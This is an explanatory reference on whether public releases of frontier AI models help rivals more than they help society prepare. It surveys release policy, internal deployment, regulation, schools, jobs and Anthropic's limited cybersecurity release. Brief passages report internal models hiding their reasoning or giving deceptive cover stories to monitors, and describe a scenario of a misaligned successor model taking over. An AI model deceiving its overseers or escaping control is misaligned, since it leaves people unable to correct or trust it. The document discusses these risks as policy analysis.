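# Do public AI model releases speed up competitors more than they prepare society?

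## What a public release is and what the question compares

A public release makes an artificial intelligence (AI) model available to anyone, through an app, a paid programming interface or downloadable files. Frontier companies, whose models are at or near the highest capability reached at the time, have long disagreed with their critics about the effects of these releases. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defends them partly on safety grounds, arguing that they give people and institutions time to adjust to each level of capability before the next arrives. Critics answer that releases also help other developers by showing them what is possible, giving them outputs to learn from and attracting investment to the field, so stronger models arrive sooner and society has less time to adjust.

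A release can both speed up competitors and prepare society, so the dispute is about which effect is larger. Preparation here means changes that reduce harm from later, stronger models, such as laws in force, patched software and tested safeguards. An increase in chatbot use does not count by itself. The other effect is the time lost because the release helps competitors.

### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access that a company can give to a model, from fully closed to fully open. It also distinguishes the model from the components that help others rebuild it, such as the training code, training settings and a technical paper. This distinction matters for rivals because a company can sell a model to millions of people without publishing anything about how it was made, or publish a detailed paper without releasing the model.

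Internal deployment, the most closed option, is a company's use of its own model, including for AI research. Rivals gain nothing from this unless the company talks about it. Companies often do. Google announced its image generator Imagen, and DeepMind its language model Gopher, when outsiders could use neither. A rival then learns that the capability is achievable and can commit people and chips to it at less risk. Replication means reaching a capability through one's own research after learning that someone else has it.

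A limited release gives a model to chosen outside users, such as security teams, before the public can use it. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 a limited release, then opened it to everyone in July 2026 after weeks of talks with US officials, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Rivals get little more from a limited release than from an announcement if the restriction holds, but it does not always hold. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing it, but the model leaked 12 days after that first stage began, according to Solaiman.

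Once the public can use a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers, rivals can collect the model's outputs. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that, besides text, some APIs may return the scores the model assigns to each possible next word, or let customers adjust the model on their own data. The developer still holds the model, though, and can monitor customers, cap their usage or cut them off.

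In an open-weight release, the developer gives up that control by publishing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A rival with the necessary hardware can then run the model, modify it and train it further without permission. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips even at reduced numerical precision, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Most individuals can't afford that, but any serious competitor can. A fully open release also includes the training data and code, so a rival can learn how the model was made.

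### How the policy arose

AI researchers once routinely published their code and trained models. Shevlane wrote that these systems had a kind of "diplomatic immunity", meaning that colleagues treated them as scientific results and not as machines that might be hazardous. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the research community.

OpenAI broke with this custom in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model predicted the next word of a text well enough to write coherent paragraphs. The company withheld the full model for fear of malicious use and released a much smaller one, with 124 million parameters (another word for weights), as an "experiment in responsible disclosure". It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full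 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, four research organisations studied the unreleased model for the company, examining subjects such as extremist propaganda and the detection of machine-written text.

The delay produced some knowledge, but other groups still gained the capability. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. These groups had a paper and the smaller models to work from, so their success does not show how much an announcement alone would have helped them. In November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, and conceded that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release". Five years after the announcement, Willison (2024) put the cost of training a model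 of that class at around $20 in *GPT-2 five years later*.

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, through an API. It later wrote in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, and that it would have learned far less from research alone.

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, turned this experience into a general argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. He wrote that a gradual transition to a world with AGI was better than a sudden one because it gave people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. He also wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. The possible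 harms he listed included accelerating an unsafe race, so he had already acknowledged that the critics' objection could one day be a reason against release.

OpenAI restated the policy in early 2025 as iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger models so that developers and society learn from each. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of progress. If AGI arrives as a sudden jump, the company argued, developers can only practise for that moment by treating today's systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". But OpenAI wrote that it might limit public access if a model's risks became unacceptable, either by restricting the model to trusted users or by releasing only tools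 that the AI had developed.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the document but objected to its account of the company's history. He had worked on the GPT-2 release and called it "100% consistent" with iterative deployment (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and nobody's reasoning had depended on AGI arriving suddenly. Brundage worried that if the company treats its caution in 2019 as a mistake, the burden of proof will fall on people with concerns about later models, who will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to stop a release.

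OpenAI has since moved partway towards him. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, still calls the fear about GPT-2 a "misplaced worry", but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment. The more important disagreement, over whether the worry was misplaced, remains. The absence of harm from GPT-2 shows that this model was fairly harmless, but nobody could know that beforehand. A staged release was a way to find out while OpenAI still held back the larger versions.

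### Three meanings of "accelerate competitors"

The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for now but thinks OpenAI's account of it overlooks the indirect effects of a release. He describes ChatGPT as a "starting gun" for spending on language models. He also says that rivals can distil or reverse-engineer an available model, and that people make decisions based on who seems to be ahead. These effects speed up different things, which the single word "acceleration" can obscure.

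Followers may shorten the leader's lead, the time by which it is ahead in capability. The leader may speed up because a release brings it revenue and data, or because it starts racing, which means developing faster than it otherwise would for fear that a rival will get there first. Total effort in the field may also grow as new companies, investors and researchers come in.

Suppose company A would reach some dangerous capability in month 12 and company B in month 18, and set the field's total effort at 100. The table shows how each kind of acceleration could occur alone after A releases a model.

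| | A reaches the capability | B reaches the capability | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | month 12 | month 18 | 100 |
| Followers close the gap | month 12 | month 15 | 100 |
| The leader moves faster | month 10 | month 18 | 100 |
| Total effort grows | month 12 | month 18 | 150 |

B closes the gap with A by training on A's outputs, without spending more. A speeds up by moving staff from testing to training, which lengthens its lead. If the new money goes to start-ups that build services on existing models, total effort grows but A's and B's dates stay the same. That money may well speed up A or B eventually, but until it does, society has lost no preparation time.

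How much time is lost to a release therefore depends on whose date matters. If the danger begins when the first company has the capability, B's progress takes away no time unless it provokes A into moving faster. If the danger begins when a less careful company has the capability, or when several companies do, the full three months that B gains are lost. Copying alone can bring a follower level with the leader but not past it, so the time lost to copying can't exceed the leader's lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Those leads might be longer without frequent releases. The lead also doesn't limit the time lost if a release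 speeds up the leader or makes the field grow.

### What is being compared

This reference compares releasing a model now with releasing it later or to fewer people. A company that holds a model back still trains the next one and uses its best model internally, so the internal-public gap grows. This gap is the difference in capability between the best model inside a company and the best one the public can use.

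Slowing development itself is a different policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies in September to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. A company can also control release, internal deployment and training separately, as Anthropic did that autumn. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. On another occasion, it delayed the full internal deployment of a model, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. It also delayed the start of pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

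Even delays to development differ greatly in effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to project their effects. The six-week pretraining delay, with other research continuing as before, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two months, though Lifland stresses that the waiting-period estimates are highly uncertain. None of these projections concerns public release. A company could adopt such a waiting period and still sell the model to the public immediately, or it could withhold every model from the public and develop at full speed.

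Holding back releases and deliberately slowing development are different policies, but they can have one effect in common. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If releases are part of how a leader speeds up the rest, holding them back also slows development somewhat. The comparison should include that side effect, but not a deliberate slowdown.

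A simple accounting shows how the two sides trade off. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Let T be the number of months until a model arrives for which society needs to be ready, if the company withholds its current model throughout. Preparation builds at a rate of r0 a month without public release and r1 with it, and release brings the arrival forward by a months. Withholding then yields r0 × T of preparation, and release yields r1 × (T − a). Release leaves society better prepared when

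a < T(1 − r0/r1).

If society would have 24 months to prepare without a release (T = 24) and a release makes preparation 1.5 times as fast (r1 = 1.5 × r0), the break-even loss of time is 8 months, because 16 months at the faster speed equal 24 months at the ordinary speed. If the release makes preparation only 10% faster, the break-even falls to about 2.2 months. If it makes preparation no faster, any lost time is a net loss.

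Companies more often postpone a release than abandon it. If a company postpones it by d months, preparation also runs at r1 after those months, so d replaces T in the formula, and a becomes the time lost by releasing now instead of d months later. At the same rates, releasing now is better than waiting six months only if a is less than two months. Estimating a, r0 and r1 from evidence is a separate, harder task.

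The formula also omits things that could change the answer. A narrower lead leaves a company less room to stop and test. With US rivals a few months apart, Amodei called even six weeks "very substantial". People can also misuse the released model long before a stronger one arrives. And faster preparation can't always make up for having less time. Suppose a law takes 20 months to pass, however interested the public becomes. At the break-even point in the example, the formula gives 16 months with release and 24 months without it the same score, but the law is in force when the stronger model arrives only in the 24-month case.

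## How public release is supposed to prepare society, and what it has done

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman's essay arguing for a gradual transition, gives reasons to expect public releases to help people prepare faster. OpenAI wanted to minimise situations in which humanity has "one shot to get it right" and to learn from weaker systems "while the stakes are relatively low".

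The argument that public release prepares society has four premises: institutions learn mainly from models they can use, small steps cause smaller shocks than large ones, wide use reveals faults that tests miss, and the steps come slowly enough for institutions to learn from them. Critics have objected to all four premises, and the last has held up worst.

### Learning from models in use

OpenAI's reason for releasing models to the public is that people need to experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves. The years before ChatGPT support this. Developers could use GPT-3 from 2020, and they could already pay for models related to the one behind ChatGPT. But most legislators took notice only when anyone could use a free app.

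But people, including those in government, can also learn about a capability without having access to it. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. The proof was made with an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model. Mills (2026) gives this as an example of how visible the power of unreleased models already is, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

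Outside inspectors can also examine what a company keeps to itself. METR, a research organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In this case, protecting a lead reduced what the public could learn. Once a model is public, anyone can test it without asking the company, and can see how it does on ordinary work as well as in demonstrations the company chooses.

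### Small steps and hidden faults

If a company withholds three models and then releases the fourth, the public has to adjust to all the accumulated change at once. Smaller steps are easier to absorb as long as harm grows roughly in line with capability, but it may not. A model that can complete nine of the ten stages of a cyberattack is of little use to an amateur, while a slightly better one may complete the whole attack. Experience with the weaker model would then give little warning.

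Small steps can also follow each other quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, answered OpenAI's 2025 restatement of its policy with *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. The response, which speaks for its individual author, objects to the word "continuous". Forecasters call AI progress continuous if each new observation fits the trend they would have drawn from earlier data, and such a trend can be very steep. OpenAI itself wrote that the future would probably differ more from today's world than today's does from the 1500s, and it expected the transformation to start within a few years. The response points out that being able to predict such an upheaval doesn't make it manageable.

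Predictable progress lets institutions that act on forecasts start early on the next problem, but these institutions are also the least likely to need a public release to persuade them to prepare.

There is better evidence that wide use reveals faults. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, threatened some of its users. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests and a small trial with users had looked good, and that it had not tested specifically for flattery before launch. Some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. Limited testing had therefore picked up a sign of the problem, but it took public use to make OpenAI act on it.

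Faults in today's models may be a poor guide to those of much stronger ones, though. The MIRI author quotes OpenAI's earlier admission that its alignment techniques (methods for making models behave as intended) rely on human supervision and would not scale to superintelligence. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. According to Mills, researchers say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced a deceptive cover story for the people monitoring them. Ordinary users would struggle to discover such a fault.

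OpenAI also argued in 2023 that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. That is a reason to give safety researchers access to strong models, which a company can do without selling the models to everyone.

### Whether the steps come slowly enough

Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI risk, argued in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) that if society needs time to adjust, as OpenAI says, a company should release one model, wait until society has fully adapted and researchers have learned everything they can from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch Bing's chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Its approach was gradual only in that the company didn't develop everything in secret and release it all at once.

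Alexander complained that harmless chatbots reduce the time left for safety research. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043, but after the recent advances they expected it in 2031. He thought they had probably overreacted, but taken at face value, the new forecast left eight years for safety research instead of twenty.

He then reconstructed three arguments that OpenAI might have for going fast anyway. One is that studying strong AI is more useful than studying weak AI, so a careful company with a two-year lead should save those two years for the period just before AI becomes dangerous. Until then, it has to keep going at full speed or it will lose its lead.

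Another argument is that if researchers find all the easy improvements to algorithms early, later progress will depend on building larger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. Society would then have more time between AI slightly smarter than people and AI far beyond them. The last argument is that some frightening but survivable accident will eventually provoke a serious response, and that this would be better five years before the real danger than five months before.

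Alexander doubted all three. They require that giving up time now gains time later, that a little time later is worth a lot of time now, and that companies and governments will behave well at that later point. Rivals had closed earlier leads within months, and the safety researchers he spoke to already had as much work as they could handle with existing models.

Events since then have mostly favoured his side. METR's main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The earlier period used for comparison ran from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next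 year. The slowdown that the computing argument predicts has not appeared after years of intense research, although it could still come at higher levels of capability.

The factor of two is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. Even the lower estimates mean that each new level of capability arrives sooner after the last, while passing a law or completing a school year takes as long as before.

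People inside the companies now share the worry about pace. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Altman wrote in April that society has to contend with each level of capability and that this "requires time". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls for an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary, so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace". By calling for this option, OpenAI has accepted that releasing models in steps doesn't guarantee enough time between them.

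### Lifland's argument about the internal-public gap

Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates of waiting periods appear above. He also thinks development is too fast, but he is wary of delaying releases. In *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), he argues that the dangerous step comes earlier, when a company uses a model internally for AI research. He tentatively advises companies to delay public release only if they also slow development and internal use.

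He simplifies the route to an AI takeover into a loop. A company deploys a model internally, where it does AI research on its own and helps build a more capable successor, which the company then releases. If the successor has both the goal of taking over and the ability, it takes over. If not, the company uses it for the next round of research.

In this account the catastrophe happens after a public release, but Lifland thinks a safety check just before release would come too late, because the model that automated the research would already have determined its successor's goals. His example is *AI 2027*, a scenario his group published, in which a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, whose goals are not the ones people intended. Company and government leaders defer to Agent-5 by December, but its descendant doesn't kill off humanity until 2030.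 He applies the same reasoning to an AI that serves one person or a small group seeking extreme power.

Delaying only the release leaves this loop running and widens the gap between internal and public capabilities. Outsiders then have less chance to understand what is happening and respond in time, and the strongest capabilities stay with a few people. The public also can't use these capabilities in ways that could reduce the danger, such as to help with safety research, reasoning or coordination. Lifland guesses that a limited release to selected researchers, officials and businesses would miss most of these benefits.

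Companies could in theory keep a dangerous model from the public forever, but he doubts they would manage it. The model might appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release. Competition would push a company to sell something so useful, and the model might escape or be stolen.

Lifland finds misuse a harder objection. He thinks delaying release reduces misuse in the near term. Over roughly one to five years he finds the effect unclear, because releases also reveal a model's risks and let more defenders prepare. Beyond that he expects delay to be harmful, though he doesn't consider the case conclusive. He also takes seriously the opposite strategy of always keeping public models well behind private ones, to give defenders with early access the largest possible advantage. That would be expensive and take great discipline, and if the public models later jumped forward,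 society might be less ready than if they had improved gradually.

Lifland concedes that the help a release gives to rivals' AI research is "plausibly the biggest downside", because it brings powerful AI closer and narrows the leader's advantage. He still guesses that the benefits of public awareness, wider access and safety work outweigh this downside, and adds that companies might block the use of their models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. But he doesn't estimate the size of the benefits or the downside. Helping rivals is also a problem for his argument, because it lets them reach automated AI research, the step he fears most, sooner.

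The first half of his case, that internal use is dangerous in itself, has more support. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already argued that testing a model just before release does little to prevent theft of the model or catastrophic misuse by people inside the company. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have nonetheless been debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

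In *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), Brinton used a chart from METR's assessment to estimate the gap between Anthropic's best internal and public models. From late February to late September 2026, the gap averaged about 5 points on AECI, the capability index in that chart.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow without new rules. When progress speeds up, the same delay before release leaves a larger difference in capability. Preparing a product takes staff and effort that a company could spend on research, and each stronger model may provoke a public backlash. The first company to reach superintelligence also stands to earn far more than it would from selling its current model a little sooner.

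Patel, a podcaster, would therefore add a condition to Amodei's proposed waiting period. No company could use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to it for 90 days. Companies could still take time to build safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research so that foreign rivals would gain less from it. Lifland favours a similar order for models nearly able to automate AI research.

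Patel thinks that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use for building the next one, because safe internal research requires all the monitoring that public use does, and more. This argument is stronger for deception than for biological weapons. If a company's monitors can't detect a model deceiving its users, they are no more reliable inside the data centre. But a public model also has to withstand determined people who want help with a biological weapon, whereas a company can screen its own staff. A rule requiring companies to release a model before using it for research would either expose the public to that danger or delay the research until the safeguards worked. Patel would welcome the delay, so his proposal is partly a way to slow development.

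### What governments did after ChatGPT

Lifland's case depends on outsiders doing something useful with what they learn from a release. ChatGPT, launched on 30 November 2022, is the best test so far, because no earlier language model had reached so many people so quickly. The table lists the main government measures that followed.

| Measure | What existed before ChatGPT | Milestone | Months after ChatGPT |
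|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim rules on generative AI | Rules on synthetic media, dated November 2022 | In force, August 2023 | 8 |
| US executive order on AI | Voluntary guidance in preparation | Signed, October 2023 | 11 |
| UK and US AI safety institutes | No such body announced | Announced, November 2023 | 11 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | AI Act proposed in April 2021 | In application, August 2025 | 32 |
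| California's SB 53 | No bill | In force, January 2026 | 37 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No bill | In force, January 2027 | 49 |

The European Union's rules were the furthest along. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's launch, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI. Member states' governments agreed their position six days after the launch, and it already covered general-purpose systems, so ChatGPT can't have put the subject on their agenda. ChatGPT did affect later changes to the Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models, the large models on which products such as ChatGPT run. Negotiators settled the final rules that December, with extra duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk because training them took more than 10^25 calculations.

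American officials had also begun work on AI risks before ChatGPT's release. Congress ordered a framework for managing those risks in a law that took effect in January 2021, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published it in January 2023. President Biden's executive order went further, requiring companies to report on the training of very large models and share their safety test results. The safety institutes are more likely to be a result of ChatGPT's release. Neither the British nor the American government had announced such a body before then. In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, Britain set up the taskforce that became its institute.

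However, more than a thousand people, including prominent AI researchers, also signed an open letter that month calling for a pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. Some of the experts who persuaded ministers had been worried for years before ChatGPT brought attention to their concerns. We can't tell from the timing whether governments would have listened a year later without ChatGPT.

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but its release elsewhere was enough to prompt Chinese regulators to act. They published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and had them in force by August. They could build on their existing rules, and they were watching Chinese companies prepare rival chatbots.

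Italy's response resulted most directly from public use. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing a data leak and the lack of any age check. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it in late April, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The regulator learned about specific faults from a public product and used existing law to get some of them fixed within a month.

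The later AI laws target models much larger than the one behind ChatGPT, with computing thresholds of 10^25 calculations in Europe and 10^26 in California and New York. Lawmakers based these thresholds more on arguments about what bigger models might do than on anything ChatGPT's users had discovered. ChatGPT's release seems to have contributed more to the political attention behind these laws than to the knowledge in them. That attention may be hard to repeat, so the response to ChatGPT is a poor guide to how much the next release would add to society's preparation.

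Governments created institutes and President Biden issued an order within a year, while the European and American laws took two and a half to four years to apply. The quick measures were also easier to undo. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and later that year his administration replaced the US safety institute with a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the field now advances at 1.4 times its earlier pace, and a new law takes as long as the European rules did, the field would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 45 months. At twice the earlier pace, it would make 64 months' worth of progress.

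Lifland also objects that these laws may widen the internal-public gap. The EU's evaluation and security duties apply to models on the European market. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish a transparency report, including assessments of catastrophic risk, before releasing a frontier model. Lifland suspects that such policies may do more harm than good if they delay only release, though he is far from confident.

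The laws do partly address internal use. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that "deploy" can usually cover more than public release. Regulators could therefore apply existing laws to some internal deployment if they adopted that reading and had enough information to act.

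### Schools and workplaces

Laws are only part of preparation, and changes in most other institutions have no set date on which they take effect. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. It divides the measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. A school worried about AI-written essays could ban them, set supervised exams where students can't use chatbots, or retest students whose marks it no longer trusts. By this definition, more students using chatbots means that AI has spread further, and the school has adapted only if the same amount of use now does less harm.

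Guidance on AI in American schools has lagged behind its use. *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, draws on national surveys of students, parents, teachers, principals and district leaders. It found that 54% of students and 53% of English, mathematics and science teachers used AI for school in 2025, increases of more than 15 percentage points in one or two years. But only 45% of principals reported any school or district policy or guidance on AI, and 34% of teachers reported a policy on AI and academic honesty. More than 80% of students said their teachers hadn't explicitly taught them how to use AI for schoolwork.

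Still, an earlier RAND survey, *More Districts Are Training Teachers on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that the share of school districts that had trained teachers on AI rose from 23% in autumn 2023 to 48% a year later. By then, 67% of low-poverty districts had provided training, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones.

Public release very probably led half of all districts to train teachers about chatbots, since it is hard to imagine them doing so if no student could use one. But much of the effort went into a problem that the release had created. That effort prepares schools for stronger models only if it still works against them, which is true of a supervised exam but not of a lesson on spotting the typical mistakes of a 2024 chatbot.

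In the workplace, institutions have had little to react to. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, in late 2023 and again in 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Most employers encouraged the use of chatbots, and many had built their own or offered training. The researchers compared users with other workers before and after the chatbots arrived and found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations. They could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average.

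These surveys predate the AI agents of 2026, which can carry out much longer tasks on their own. Even so, Patel wrote in December 2026 that, as far as the data showed, AI had not yet automated white-collar jobs from end to end, and that systems able to start doing so were probably only a year or two away. If he is right, four years of public use have given employment agencies and welfare systems little practice with the automation of whole white-collar jobs, the shock that matters most to them, because the changes so far have been too small for them to notice.

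Wider use may not close this gap in experience. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls the difference between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense". Many people therefore judge AI by tasks far below its limits. In 2026 the company addressed economic policy in *Industrial policy for the intelligence age*, which says that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" on the way to superintelligence. It describes its own proposals for sharing prosperity and building resilient institutions as "intentionally early and exploratory".

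## Preparing before or without a public release

Some preparation doesn't require the public to have used a model. The developers of a web browser can make it safer if they have a list of its flaws and time to fix them, whether or not anyone else has used the model that found the flaws. Anthropic tried this approach in 2026, when it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected defenders but withheld it from everyone else.

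### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company spent 24 hours checking that an early version wouldn't damage internal systems before staff began using it on 24 February 2026. This was the company's first such review. In later tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and worked out by itself how to exploit them. This ability could help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, and said it would not make it generally available. The company's safety policy did not require this restriction.

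Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme that gave defenders access. The programme's 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software took part. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw would have let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

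The best-documented results come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could use, had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. One such flaw is usually not enough to take over the browser, because it has other layers of protection.

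Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The model's advantage was finding so many bugs so quickly.

The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had early access and tested these abilities independently of Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts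 and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

The institute repeated the test in May with a newer version of the model, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

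The public meanwhile got weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, was not more capable than the company's best model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release. On 9 June, 15 weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began, Anthropic released a successor in two forms with the same weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but filters detected requests about hacking and passed them to Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had no such filters and went only to vetted partners. US export controls later forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for a short period.

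Anthropic followed the same pattern later in the year with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which had the strongest hacking abilities of any models it had released. In October it let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. A company can therefore release most of a model's abilities while holding back a dangerous one, if its filters work. Anthropic judged the filters on Fable 5 extremely difficult to break, though not impossible.

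### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Fixing them was much slower than finding them. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which its model estimated contained 6,202 serious vulnerabilities. Of the 1,752 that reviewers had checked, about 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

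Anthropic had reported about 530 serious vulnerabilities to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reports, or about 6%. These figures are early, because developers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Releasing the model to everyone would have sent them more reports and given them no more time to fix the flaws.

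Public models had still helped defenders get ready. After fixing the flaws that Anthropic sent in February, Mozilla used Opus 4.6 to build its own system for finding and checking bugs. The system found serious bugs, and when Mythos Preview became available, the engineers only had to swap in the new model. Businesses also used Opus 4.7, another public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were faster than the open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code. This supports OpenAI's argument that people learn from weaker models how to prepare for stronger ones. However, the defenders learned how to organise the work, which did not require public access to Mythos Preview.

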